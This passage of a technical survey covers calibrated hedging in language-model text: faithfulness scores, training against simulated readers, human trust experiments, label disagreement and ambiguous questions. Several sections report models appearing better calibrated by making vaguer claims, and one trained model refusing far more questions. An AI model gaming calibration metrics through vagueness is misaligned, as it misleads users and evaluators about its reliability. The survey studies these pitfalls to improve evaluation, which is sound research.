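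GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a MetaFaith prompt, scored 0.61 and 0.70 for faithfulness, below both trained 8-billion-parameter models. But Gemini's Brier score of 0.15 was better than either trained model's, so its sampled answers were a better guide to the truth, even though its words matched those answers less closely.

Using a separate model to turn scores into words can introduce errors. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, studied that step alone. They gave nine models, mostly small but including GPT-5.4, 100 numbers drawn from a known distribution and had them choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A second set of phrases described how uncertain the estimate itself was. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but they often gave a weaker phrase to a higher probability than to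 a lower one, and they did much worse at describing uncertainty. Supplying the distribution's summary values didn't fix this. The scenario, such as cancer or a restaurant recommendation, also affected which phrase they chose. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues reduce the risk of such errors by giving the rewriting model a list of suitable hedges for each score.

### Hedges in longer text

Nearly all of these results come from short answers. At least 98% of the answers that Eikema and colleagues trained on made a single claim. Liu and Cohan asked for brief answers and leave long text to future work. *MetaFaith* allowed up to 250 tokens, and RLMF's tests include worked mathematics solutions of several sentences, but their datasets are mostly questions and problems, not requests for biographies or essays.

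Longer text makes the model's own confidence harder to define, because some sampled answers don't mention a given claim. Yona and colleagues count only contradictions, so if six of ten samples omit the chemist's invented medal and none contradicts it, stating the medal as fact would score as perfectly faithful. *MetaFaith* counts each omission as half a contradiction, which gives the claim a confidence of 0.7.

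A hedge in a paragraph can also cover several claims or just one. If the biography opens with "I'm not certain of the details, but" and then states all five claims, a judge might give every claim a decisiveness of 0.5, for a faithfulness of 0.74, or apply the phrase only to the birthplace, for 0.66. The score with no hedge was 0.72, so the blanket disclaimer raises it by 0.02 at best. On 800 texts of various lengths that people had rated for decisiveness, the judge's scores in *MetaFaith* had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings, about as high as on short answers. People rated whole texts, so this doesn't show whether the judge assigns hedges to the right claims.

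Repeating a phrase after every sentence is also tiresome to read. People preferred RLMF's rewritten text to the output of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. These ratings don't measure what probability readers inferred from the words.

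## Judging hedged text by the predictions its readers make

Band and colleagues directly measure what people come to believe after reading a hedged text, which ratings of how natural or decisive the text sounds don't show. A person asks a model for a long text, later gets a question on the same subject, and uses the text to assign a probability to each possible answer. The text counts as calibrated if those probabilities are calibrated. Evaluators don't have to split the text into claims or decide what number "probably" stands for, because the reader does both while answering.

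### The definition and its three strengths

Let $z$ be the text, $x$ the later question and $y$ its correct answer. The reader is a function $f$ that maps the question and the text to a forecast $f(x,z)$, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. A model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the forecasts are calibrated over the questions, answers and texts that occur. Whether a model is calibrated can therefore depend on the reader and on the mix of questions.

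Suppose a doctor reads a model's note about a patient and assigns a probability of 0.6 to condition A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C. Her forecasts can be calibrated in three senses, from weakest to strongest.

| Strength | Condition | For the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | $\Pr(\text{top answer correct} \mid \text{its probability is } \beta) = \beta$ | When the likeliest condition gets 0.6, the patient has it 60% of the time |
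| Classwise | $\Pr(Y = y \mid f(x,z)_y = \beta) = \beta$ for every $y$ | When B gets 0.3, likeliest or not, the patient has B 30% of the time |
| Distribution | $\Pr(Y = y \mid f(x,z) = p) = p_y$ for every $y$ and $p$ | Among patients with exactly this forecast, 60% have A, 30% B and 10% C |

Confidence calibration applies the ordinary definition of calibration to the answer the reader thinks most likely. It is the only one of the three that Band and colleagues measure in their tests, using the ECE of the reader's highest probability.

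### A decision about checking a claim

Suppose an editor reads that Marta Kolvig took her doctorate in 1958 and can either print the claim or check it first. Checking carries a loss of 1, and printing a false claim carries a loss of 5. If the claim has probability $p$ of being true, printing it unchecked has an expected loss of $5(1-p)$, so she should do that only if $p$ is above 0.8. If the text reads "I am 75% sure it was 1958", the expected loss from printing is 1.25, so she checks. If the text gives 1958 without a hedge and she takes it as certain, she expects no loss and prints it.

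The table extends this to 100 such claims, of which 75 are true.

| What the text conveys | What the editor does | Cost she expects | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainty about all 100 | prints all | 0 | 125 |
| 75% on all 100 | checks all | 100 | 100 |
| 95% on 60 claims, 45% on 40 | prints 60, checks 40 | 55 | 55 |

Drawing on earlier work in decision theory, Band and colleagues prove that calibrated forecasts give a reader two guarantees. Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast does at least as well, on average, as other rules for acting on the same forecast, and she can work out in advance how much her decisions will lose. The flat text in the first row provides neither guarantee, since the editor would have lost less by checking everything and had expected to lose nothing.

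The texts in the other two rows are both calibrated, yet the editor's loss is almost twice as large with one as with the other. The guarantees don't rule this out because they apply only to different ways of using the same forecast.

The guarantees cover more decisions when the calibration is stronger. Confidence calibration covers decisions in which a person either acts on the likeliest answer or declines at a fixed loss, and all wrong answers carry the same loss. The editor's choice meets these conditions, but the doctor's may not. If missing condition C would kill the patient, the doctor needs the 0.1 for C to be accurate, and confidence calibration only concerns A, the likeliest condition. Distribution calibration covers any set of losses, but Band and colleagues say it is very difficult to achieve in practice.

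### Training on a simulated reader's forecasts

Ideally the model would learn from the consequences of real decisions, but data on these is hard to collect, so Band and colleagues use the reader's forecasts instead. They take questions with known answers from TriviaQA and turn each into a request for a paragraph, such as one about the classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples. Training then has three steps.

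1. **Summaries.** Llama 2 7B writes eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2, a larger model, merges each set of eight into one paragraph that states how often the claims recur, so a claim found in six of the eight might get "75% sure". Llama trains on these summaries and learns to write in one pass what would otherwise take eight samples and a summary.
2. **Simulated reader.** Claude 2 reads the new model's paragraphs and forecasts the answers to a separate set of 20,000 questions. Two smaller models learn to imitate it. One lists the answers that a paragraph offers, and the other gives each of them a probability.
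3. **Reinforcement learning.** On 40,000 more questions, the model earns a reward based on the probability that the simulated reader gives to the correct answer.

With $\tilde f$ for the simulated reader, the main part of the reward is

$$R = \log \tilde f(x,z)_y - \lambda\,\Bigl|\,1 - \sum_{y'} \tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|,$$

where $\lambda$ is 5. The first term is the log score, a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model's knowledge leaves two possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with 40%. A paragraph that conveys exactly those odds earns −0.67 on average. A paragraph that states the likelier answer flatly earns 0 when it is right and about −9.2 when it is wrong, because the researchers treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001. Its average is −3.7.

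The second term is necessary because the small reader scores each answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. Without it, a paragraph could get the top reward by leading the reader to assign a probability of 1 to both answers. Band and colleagues prove that the reward is a proper scoring rule whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.

The log score also rewards a paragraph for mentioning the correct answer as an alternative, and the trained model lists alternatives. For the book with the barrel of apples, it gave a 75% chance to the correct answer, *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book.

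### Results on Llama 2 7B

In the main test, Claude 2 acts as the reader and is told to ignore what it already knows. The table gives accuracy and ECE (in points) on new TriviaQA questions, on two unfamiliar question sets, SciQ (science exam questions) and BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts), and on biographies of 500 people. The first row shows a version of Llama rewarded only for correct answers.

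| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | SciQ accuracy | SciQ ECE | BioASQ accuracy | BioASQ ECE | Biographies accuracy | Biographies ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, accuracy reward | 63.3 | 36.7 | 56.1 | 43.9 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 39.9 | 60.1 |
| Llama, trained on summaries | 61.0 | 16.6 | 54.9 | 31.3 | 38.5 | 38.9 | 44.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama, reader's log score | 64.7 | 10.8 | 56.9 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 46.8 | 26.6 |
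| GPT-4, plain request | 78.0 | 22.0 | 66.2 | 33.8 | 62.1 | 37.9 | 71.8 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4, example summaries in prompt | 80.4 | 11.9 | 70.5 | 22.5 | 61.4 | 28.1 | – | – |

Comparing the last Llama row with the first makes the method look better than it is. The evaluation assigns a confidence of 1 to text without confidence statements, so the ECE in the first row is 100 minus the accuracy. A model that attached "about 65% sure" to every answer would have had a much lower ECE. The trained model did more than repeat one confidence level, as the reliability diagrams show. On TriviaQA, its confidences cover a wide range and accuracy stays close to them throughout.

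A stronger baseline is the procedure the model learned from, which takes eight samples from Llama and has Claude 2 summarise them at test time. Its ECE is 11.2 points on TriviaQA, 29.5 on SciQ and 37.4 on BioASQ. The trained model does about as well on TriviaQA and better on the two science datasets, in a single pass and without Claude.

Calibration still gets much worse on unfamiliar subjects. If all the calibration error on BioASQ is overconfidence, the reader's average confidence there was about 73%, compared with 76% on TriviaQA, although accuracy was 26 points lower. The model apparently hedged only slightly more on BioASQ. Part of the error may come from the scoring, which counts a paragraph that offers no answer as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

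The model was trained only on trivia paragraphs, so the biographies test whether its hedges are accurate throughout a different kind of text. Claude 2 graded the biographies claim by claim, much as FActScore does, and assigned each hedge a probability, using a short table to convert verbal hedges to numbers. The model's ECE was 26.6 points, less than half that of the version trained for accuracy but about two and a half times its own ECE on TriviaQA.

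These results are from 2024 and come from a small model that is now old. GPT-4 got close to the trained model's ECE on TriviaQA and SciQ with eight example summaries in its prompt and no further training. This suggests that stronger models may need less training to write such text, but it doesn't show how today's models would score.

### Who the readers were

Band and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test with paid workers on 1,008 questions. The ECE was 11.6 points for the model trained on the log score, 16.3 for the one trained on summaries and 40.4 for the one trained on accuracy, all close to the simulated results. They conclude that training with a simulated reader also improves the forecasts of human readers.

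The human test was narrow. Of 117 workers who took a qualifying test, 32 passed. The researchers gave those 32 a second test of about an hour and kept the best 15, then dropped five whose agreement with Claude fell sharply and removed their labels. They told the workers to read the text literally and used only examples with numerical confidence. The workers could also see the correct answer. They recorded the probability that the text implied for its top answer and marked whether that answer was correct, which is closer to transcribing than to forecasting.

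Even these readers often differed from Claude. Their confidences correlated with Claude's at 0.63 on the final model's paragraphs, compared with 0.99 on paragraphs without hedges. The test shows that careful people can extract usable numbers from the text, but not that someone reading normally would end up with calibrated beliefs.

The instruction to ignore prior knowledge also matters. Suppose the editor reads 100 claims marked "75% sure", of which 25 are false, and she knows enough to recognise ten of the false ones herself. Of the remaining 90 claims, 75 (83%) are true. Printing them all would cost 75 and checking them all would cost 90, so she should print them without checking. If she still relies on the stated 75%, she will be too cautious, because that figure was calibrated for a reader with no prior knowledge.

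Simulated readers, like the models that judge hedges, may be swayed by knowing the answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) encountered this problem in *LACIE*, where they trained a model against a simulated listener. The listener's own knowledge influenced its judgments, so they deleted the answer from each response and had the listener judge only the remaining wording. Band and colleagues used Claude 2 to make the forecasts in both training and their main test, so any such bias would have affected both. They got similar results with human readers, which suggests that the effect wasn't large.

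### Which questions the reader has to answer

In training, each paragraph was tested with a single question, which was already in the request for the paragraph. The reward therefore depended almost entirely on one of the paragraph's many claims. In one published example, the model was asked about the periods when most plants don't grow continuously, and it correctly named dormancy. It then gave a 50% chance that dormancy lasts several months and a 50% chance that it lasts several years, odds that no training question would have tested.

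How precise a text has to be also depends on the questions. Suppose Kolvig actually received her doctorate in 1957 and there are three versions of the biography.

| Text | Probability for 1957 | Log score, "Which year?" | Log score, "Which decade?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 0 | −9.2 | 0 |
| in the 1950s | 0.1 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 60% for 1958, 20% each for 1957 and 1959 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0 |

If the reader has to name the year, the vague text does worse than the one that spreads its confidence over specific years, but all three texts are equally good if the reader only has to name the decade. A model trained with this reward therefore can't gain by being vague about whatever the questions ask, but the reward doesn't penalize it for being vague about anything else.

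Scoring claim by claim doesn't give this protection. On biographies, the model trained only on summaries had a higher share of correct claims than the one trained for accuracy, 44.5% against 39.9%. Band and colleagues found this surprising and attribute it to a higher proportion of claims that are less precise but still correct. In their example about Rory Byrne, who designed racing cars, the accuracy-trained model gives a year for each of his moves between teams. The model trained on the log score is certain that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars, which is harder to get wrong. The gain in accuracy on biographies is thus partly a change in what the models chose to say. (Conformal Linguistic Calibration, a later method, makes claims less specific on purpose.)

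### Training for a listener who accepts or rejects

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use a simpler reader than the one above. Their listener doesn't forecast an answer. It decides whether to accept the one it is given. They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions from Mistral 7B and had another copy of the same model estimate how likely it was to accept each response. A response counts as accepted if this probability is above 0.66, the median in the training data. They then trained the speaker with DPO, using this order of preference:

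1. a correct answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects
2. a correct answer that it rejects
3. a wrong answer that it accepts.

This order makes accepting a wrong answer the worst outcome, as it is for the editor. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of the listener's acceptance probability rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral 7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B. Some of the change came from refusals, as Mistral gave no usable answer to 25% of the questions after training, compared with under 1% before.

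Five paid annotators accepted or rejected answers to 100 questions from the untrained and trained versions of Mistral. The researchers excluded answers that the annotators already knew, which left 79 answers from the untrained version and 78 from the trained version.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |
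| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 49% | 64% |
| Cost at the editor's prices | 176 | 116 |

The last row uses a penalty of 5 for each wrong answer accepted and 1 for each rejection, as if the reader then looked the answer up. Training cuts the total penalty by a third, but checking every answer would have given a lower total, 79 before training and 78 after it. With these penalties, a reader should accept an answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct, and even after training only 64% of the accepted answers were. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer were 2 instead of 5, relying on the trained model's hedging would have been better than checking every answer, with a total of 65 instead of 78.

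This is a small test with short trivia answers, so it doesn't replicate the results on paragraphs. But it supports the underlying idea, because a different training method, reader and set of models produced a change in the same direction. As a side effect of training for acceptance, the model added more detail to its answers and sometimes sounded dismissive. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and included "Duh" in its reasoning. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this off-putting.

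### Readers fitted to human data

Two papers from 2026 fit the simulated reader to human behavior. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a simulator on about 21,000 decisions that people made after reading a text and an explanation of it. The simulator predicts 71.0% of individual decisions correctly, and its probabilities have an ECE of 4 points.

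People who read the same text and explanation did not always make the same decision. A predictor that sees only the text and the explanation could therefore predict at most 72.9% of individual decisions correctly, by always choosing the majority's decision.

*KnowledgeGain* (2026) accounts for prior knowledge by having readers answer questions before and after reading a science news article, and it scores the article by how much their accuracy improves. The simulated readers imitate groups of people found in a human study. Each one writes a short note of what it remembers from the article, then answers from the note alone. The method tunes these readers to match how often people are right, wrong or say they don't know, which distinguishes filling a gap from correcting a misconception. The score measures what readers learn, not whether their confidence is appropriate, but the same before-and-after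 design would work if readers gave probabilities.

### How length and wording affect trust

Instructions to read literally remove the habits that ordinary readers bring to a text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied some of those habits in experiments with 301 people. Participants saw a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

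With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The models' own confidence, taken from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, though perhaps not by the same amount as in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly. The models were right on only 50 to 63% of these questions, and participants had no particular reason to expect so many errors.

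A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. They opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and were either long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or only the hedge and the answer (9 words).

As expected, wording had a strong effect, and each step up in stated certainty raised people's confidence. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare hedge. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare hedges. Both values are low partly because the experiment assigned hedges without regard to the model's confidence, so the wording carried no information about which answers were correct.

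Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether these results hold for longer open-ended answers. If they do, a hedge's effect would depend on how much text surrounds it. A reader might take "75% sure" at face value in a nine-word answer but give the same claim a higher probability in a detailed paragraph. A simulated reader that only extracts the number would not reproduce this difference, so training against it would not teach the model to correct for it.

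The researchers also estimated what would happen if hedges matched the model's confidence. They reanalyzed the second experiment, keeping only the responses whose wording happened to suit the model's confidence. On these responses, people's calibration error fell well below its level with ordinary explanations, and their AUROC improved for all three models. The researchers chose the cutoffs for a match to give good results, but they report that the exact values made little difference.

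Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Matching the hedges to the model's confidence improved their forecasts but not the accuracy of their answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge helps the editor because she can look the claim up, but participants had only the model's response and their own knowledge. A participant who learns that an answer has a 40% chance of being correct, and who can't tell the other three options apart, should still choose that answer.

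## Claims that are vague, partly true or disputed

Every score described so far compares a confidence with a verdict of true or false. Many ordinary sentences can't be judged simply true or false, so it is unclear what a confidence of 70% should match. Five sentences from a longer biography of Marta Kolvig show the main reasons.

| Case | Sentence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | She was a renowned chemist. | People can agree on her whole record and still disagree about "renowned". |
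| Partly true | She took her doctorate in 1958. | She took a doctorate, but in 1957. |
| Underspecified | She published more than 100 papers. | It is true if conference papers count and false if only journal articles do. |
| Disputed | Her method made the modern fuel cell possible. | Historians who know the evidence disagree. |
| Undecidable | She wrote the first draft of her 1963 paper alone. | It is true or false, but no draft or letter survives. |

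### Three readings of "70%"

A confidence score is usually read as the probability that a claim is true. Under this reading, the claim is either true or false, and the score would move to 0 or 1 if the missing evidence turned up.

The number attached to a claim can also show how true the claim is. A woman who is 175 cm tall is tall to some extent, and measuring her again won't settle whether she is tall. A score of 0.7 for "she is tall" would then mean that the claim is partly true, and would express no doubt. LoVeC's grader rated sentences by degree of truth.

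Finally, the number can be the share of competent judges who would accept the claim, so 0.7 means that 70 of 100 historians would accept the claim about the fuel cell. Someone then has to decide who counts as competent. If 90% of historians but only 50% of chemists accept the claim, the share in an equal mix is 0.7, which is not the share in either group.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers often switch, without noticing, between the probability that a claim is true and the share of judges who would call it true. A common explanation of calibration is that an event with a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time, but the event could be that the model is right or that a person picks a certain label. If a model splits its probability evenly between two labels, people may be divided, or the model may not know. Baan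 and colleagues conclude that one set of probabilities can't represent both human disagreement and the model's uncertainty. They propose using the model's probabilities to describe the spread of human labels and estimating its errors separately.

A probability of truth suits a claim that can't currently be settled, although nobody can score it yet. It also suits a partly true claim once the claim is split into parts, with perhaps 0.95 for "she took a doctorate" and 0.6 for "in 1958". An underspecified claim needs one probability for each meaning. Suppose a model says that a researcher published more than 100 papers. It is 95% sure of this if all papers count but 10% sure if only journal articles do, and there is a 60% chance that the reader counts all papers. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. That number is correct but not very helpful, because the model is fairly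 sure of the answer under either meaning. It would be better to write "more than 100, counting conference papers".

The share of judges who call a claim true is a suitable target for disputed claims, at least when further evidence is unlikely to settle them. Vague claims could be scored against either that share or a degree of truth. But a degree of truth can't be checked against a frequency, and the obvious way to measure it is to average several people's answers, which is close to measuring the share, so the share is the practical choice for scoring.

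### The score against a random judge

Suppose a share $q$ of judges accept a claim and the model reports $p$. Pick one judge at random and let $y$ be 1 if that judge accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is 0 when the model reports the share exactly. The second measures the judges' disagreement, which no model can remove. With $q = 0.7$, reporting 0.7 gives a score of 0.21, and reporting 1 gives 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. The table compares this score with two others that look similar.

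| Reported $p$ | Squared error, random judge | Squared error, majority label | Absolute error, random judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Only the first score is lowest at a confidence of 0.7. Treating the majority's verdict as the truth rewards a model for ignoring the 30% who disagree. Absolute error does the same, even when the verdict comes from a randomly chosen judge, because it isn't a proper scoring rule for single verdicts.

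The term $q(1-q)$ is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect comparisons between models on one test. But it makes scores from different tests hard to compare, since a perfect model scores 0.21 on claims that split judges 70 to 30 and 0 on claims that all judges accept. Researchers can avoid this by comparing $p$ with the share itself, but they must estimate the share, and estimating it from $m$ judges per claim adds $q(1-q)/m$ to the squared error on average. For $q = 0.7$, that is 0.042 with five judges and 0.002 with 100.

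### ECE with majority labels and with judges' labels

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known demonstration of the problem with majority labels. It uses the ChaosNLI dataset, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Graders make the same kind of judgement when they check a claim against a source. The dataset's makers chose pairs on which earlier labels were close, and some remain evenly split. Asked whether "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" implies that the woman is sewing, 35 people said yes, 31 said neither and 34 saw a contradiction.

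The researchers then imagined a perfect model, which reports exactly the share of judges who chose each label. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1, but its average confidence is only about 0.75, which gives it an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier, had an ECE of 0.14 and so looked better calibrated than the perfect model. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the judges' shares (DistCE) fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The scaling also reduced the number of sentence pairs on which RoBERTa matched the judges almost exactly.

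They conclude that ECE doesn't apply where people inherently disagree, and propose item-level measures such as DistCE instead. The problem seems to come more from using the majority label than from ECE. If each item keeps the label of one randomly chosen judge, the perfect model's ECE approaches 0 as the test grows. They also call DistCE a proper scoring rule. This is true when the target is the share itself, or a good estimate of it from 100 people. With one judge per item, DistCE is the same as the measure in the last column of the table above, and favours overconfidence.

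Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, changes the formula instead of the labels. SMECE sensibly extends ECE by replacing the share of true items in each bin with the average of labels that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, such as a radiologist's statement that a scan is 70% likely to show cancer. His argument that ECE gives better scores to overconfident models is less convincing. He says that when the true probability is 0.51, a model reporting 0.99 would score better. That holds for absolute error computed one case at a time, but ECE averages over a bin first. If 51 of 100 such cases are positive, a model that reports 0.51 has an ECE of 0 and one that reports 0.99 has an ECE of 0.48. His stronger result is that rounding labels to 0 or 1, which does the same damage as a majority vote, keeps a perfect model's ECE near 0.115 however large the sample.

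Recalibration on majority labels can also make a model's calibration worse. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a small artificial dataset in which judges agree on two groups of items and split 70 to 30 on a third group. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels lowered the usual ECE from 3.3 to 1.1 points. But ECE measured against the labels of randomly drawn judges rose from 6.3 to 9.6 points, with the error concentrated in the disputed group.

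They then tried to fix this on ChaosNLI and other datasets by changing only the labels used for fitting. The table shows ECE against random judges for a large RoBERTa model.

| Temperature scaling fitted to | ECE (points) |
|---|---|
| nothing (unscaled model) | 27.8 |
| majority labels | 10.6 |
| all the judges' labels | 3.2 |
| one randomly chosen judge per item | 2.8 |

The last row is useful when the annotation budget is small, because fitting one number needs only one human verdict per claim, provided that verdict hasn't been replaced with the majority's. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better than temperature scaling, which supports the view of Tao, Luo and colleagues that the problem is the target the corrections are fitted to. However, these were classifiers choosing among three labels, and none of the papers in this group tested claims from long answers.

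Like any ECE, ECE against random judges can be low even when a model gives every claim the same confidence. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) detects this by splitting the Brier score against human shares into the same three parts as before. The resolution term shows whether the model's confidence separates claims that people agree on from claims that divide them.

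Models don't seem to make that separation on their own. In *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), confidence was generally not lower on items where annotators disagreed, although each item had only three to five annotators. Training on the spread of human labels can help. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used 9,553 online comments, each with five human labels for how severe the bullying was. A model trained this way had better Brier and log scores than baselines without that training, even after both were recalibrated the same way. In the published examples, the baseline put most of its probability on one label where the annotators disagreed.

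### When some of the judges are wrong

A split among judges doesn't always mean that a claim is disputed. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes differences in what people believe the right label to be from mistakes in how they express that belief. Historians who disagree about the fuel cell hold different beliefs, while a tired annotator who clicks the wrong button has made a mistake. Asking the same people again a week later would help to tell the two apart, since people should mostly repeat their considered opinions but not their slips.

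For a claim with one true answer, the share of judges who accept it can be a poor estimate of the probability that it is true. According to *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), when 60% of annotators choose an option, their vote share is calibrated only if that option is right on 60% of the questions with such a split. This isn't guaranteed, because if 70% of people believe a misconception, the share is 0.7 but the probability that it is true is 0.

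Collecting labels from more people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that when annotators make errors about a single truth, averaging their labels or taking a majority vote does not in general remove the resulting bias in ECE. In an earlier example, a grader that flipped 10% of labels turned a true share of 0.95 into 0.86, and averaging the labels of 200 such graders would also give 0.86. A majority vote would help if the graders made their mistakes independently, but not if they shared the same misconception. Because a majority vote can make the score more accurate for a date of birth but makes it less accurate for a disputed claim, a researcher has to decide which kind of claim it is before choosing the labels.

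### Ambiguous questions

Sometimes the trouble starts with the question. Someone who asks where "the new Fallout game" takes place could mean any of several games, depending on the year. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate doubt about what a question means from doubt about the answer. With $d$ for a possible meaning, the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ is

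$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q),$$

which is the sum used above for Kolvig's papers. Such questions are common. An earlier study had found that more than half of the questions in NQ-Open, a standard set drawn from real searches, are underspecified.

On the unambiguous part of that set, they tested Google's PaLM model. Counting how many of ten sampled answers matched the model's main answer gave an ECE of 10.3 points, compared with 14.1 for the answer's likelihood and 24.2 for self-judgement. Likelihood ranked answers slightly better than sampling did. They report that sampling helped more on ambiguous questions, but none of the signals reliably identified which questions were ambiguous. The best was right 58% of the time, only slightly better than always answering "ambiguous", which would have been right 53% of the time.

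*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that disagreement between sampled answers can make a model look either too doubtful or too sure. Correct answers look more doubtful when a question has several, as with Katherine Ryan's profession. When a question is underspecified, the model often settles on one meaning and answers consistently, so it looks surer than it does on questions it gets wrong. Some models' stated confidence detected underspecification better than sampling or token probabilities did. Similarly, in *MAQA* (2024), the AUROC of confidence methods fell much more on questions with several right answers than on ambiguous ones, which the paper suggests mostly call for a single answer.

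In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's sampled answers alone cannot distinguish a question with several correct answers from one the model is unsure about. One example question asks for a princess in *Frozen*. Elsa appears with the film 188 times in their source texts and Anna 91 times, so they set the correct distribution at 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that answers in those proportions has an entropy of 0.63 and makes no mistakes. If the same model split its answers 67 to 33 between two birthplaces for Judi Dench, the entropy would also be 0.63, but at least 33% of the answers would be false.

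They report that existing confidence methods fell to nearly random performance on two question sets with distributions of this kind. But they measure error as distance from the co-occurrence counts, so a model that always answers "Elsa" counts as badly wrong, although its user gets a correct answer every time.

Varying answers don't by themselves show whether the question is ambiguous or the model doesn't know the answer. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarified versions of a question and measures how much the model's predictions differ between them. For example, if the model consistently gives one answer to "How many papers did Kolvig publish?" when the question is limited to journal articles and another when it covers all papers, the original question is ambiguous. If the answers to each clarified version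 still vary, the model doesn't know.

### How vagueness improves the scores

Earlier examples showed that a vaguer claim can get a better Brier score. Vagueness can also lower ECE, even if the model's confidence stays the same. Suppose a model dates the doctorates of 100 chemists, with 0.99 confidence in each answer. It can give the correct year for 60 of them, the correct decade for 90 and the correct century for 99.

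| The model states | Share true | ECE (points) | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| the year | 0.60 | 39 | 0.392 |
| the decade | 0.90 | 9 | 0.098 |
| the century | 0.99 | 0 | 0.010 |

A model can appear calibrated by saying less, without learning anything about its own reliability. A word such as "renowned" conveys even less, since a lenient grader will accept it for almost anyone with a biography.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, pair accuracy with a measure of how specific the answer is. Their setting, GRANOLA, gives each question a list of correct answers from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer is accurate if it matches any entry. If the finest entry it matches is number $i$, its informativeness is

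$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)},$$

and a wrong answer or a refusal gets 0. The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly coarser answers lose value. A language model wrote the lists for 12,452 questions with the help of Wikidata descriptions. In a manual check of 124 questions, every listed answer was correct, but 6% were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

For the chemists, the measure can reverse the order in the table above. If each step down halves the value, stating the year scores 0.60, the decade 0.45 and the century 0.25. If each step reduces the value by only 20%, the scores are 0.60, 0.72 and 0.63, so the decade scores highest. This seems right, since a model that is only 60% sure of a year may well do better to name the decade. But the result depends on $\lambda$, and no experiment can determine the right value for every user. The levels also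 aren't evenly spaced. Going from "Rock Records" to "a Taiwanese record label" carries the same penalty as going from a town to its county, although the first step loses far more information.

Yona and colleagues used the measure to test DRAG, a method that samples several answers and keeps what they have in common. For example, ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958 for the economist Mark Bils's birthday, so DRAG would answer "1958", which is correct. The table shows approximate results for PaLM 2-M, a Google model. The last column comes from subtraction.

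| Method | Wrong | Refused | Correct but coarse | Correct at the finest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 50% | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| DRAG | 36% | 7% | 20% | 37% |

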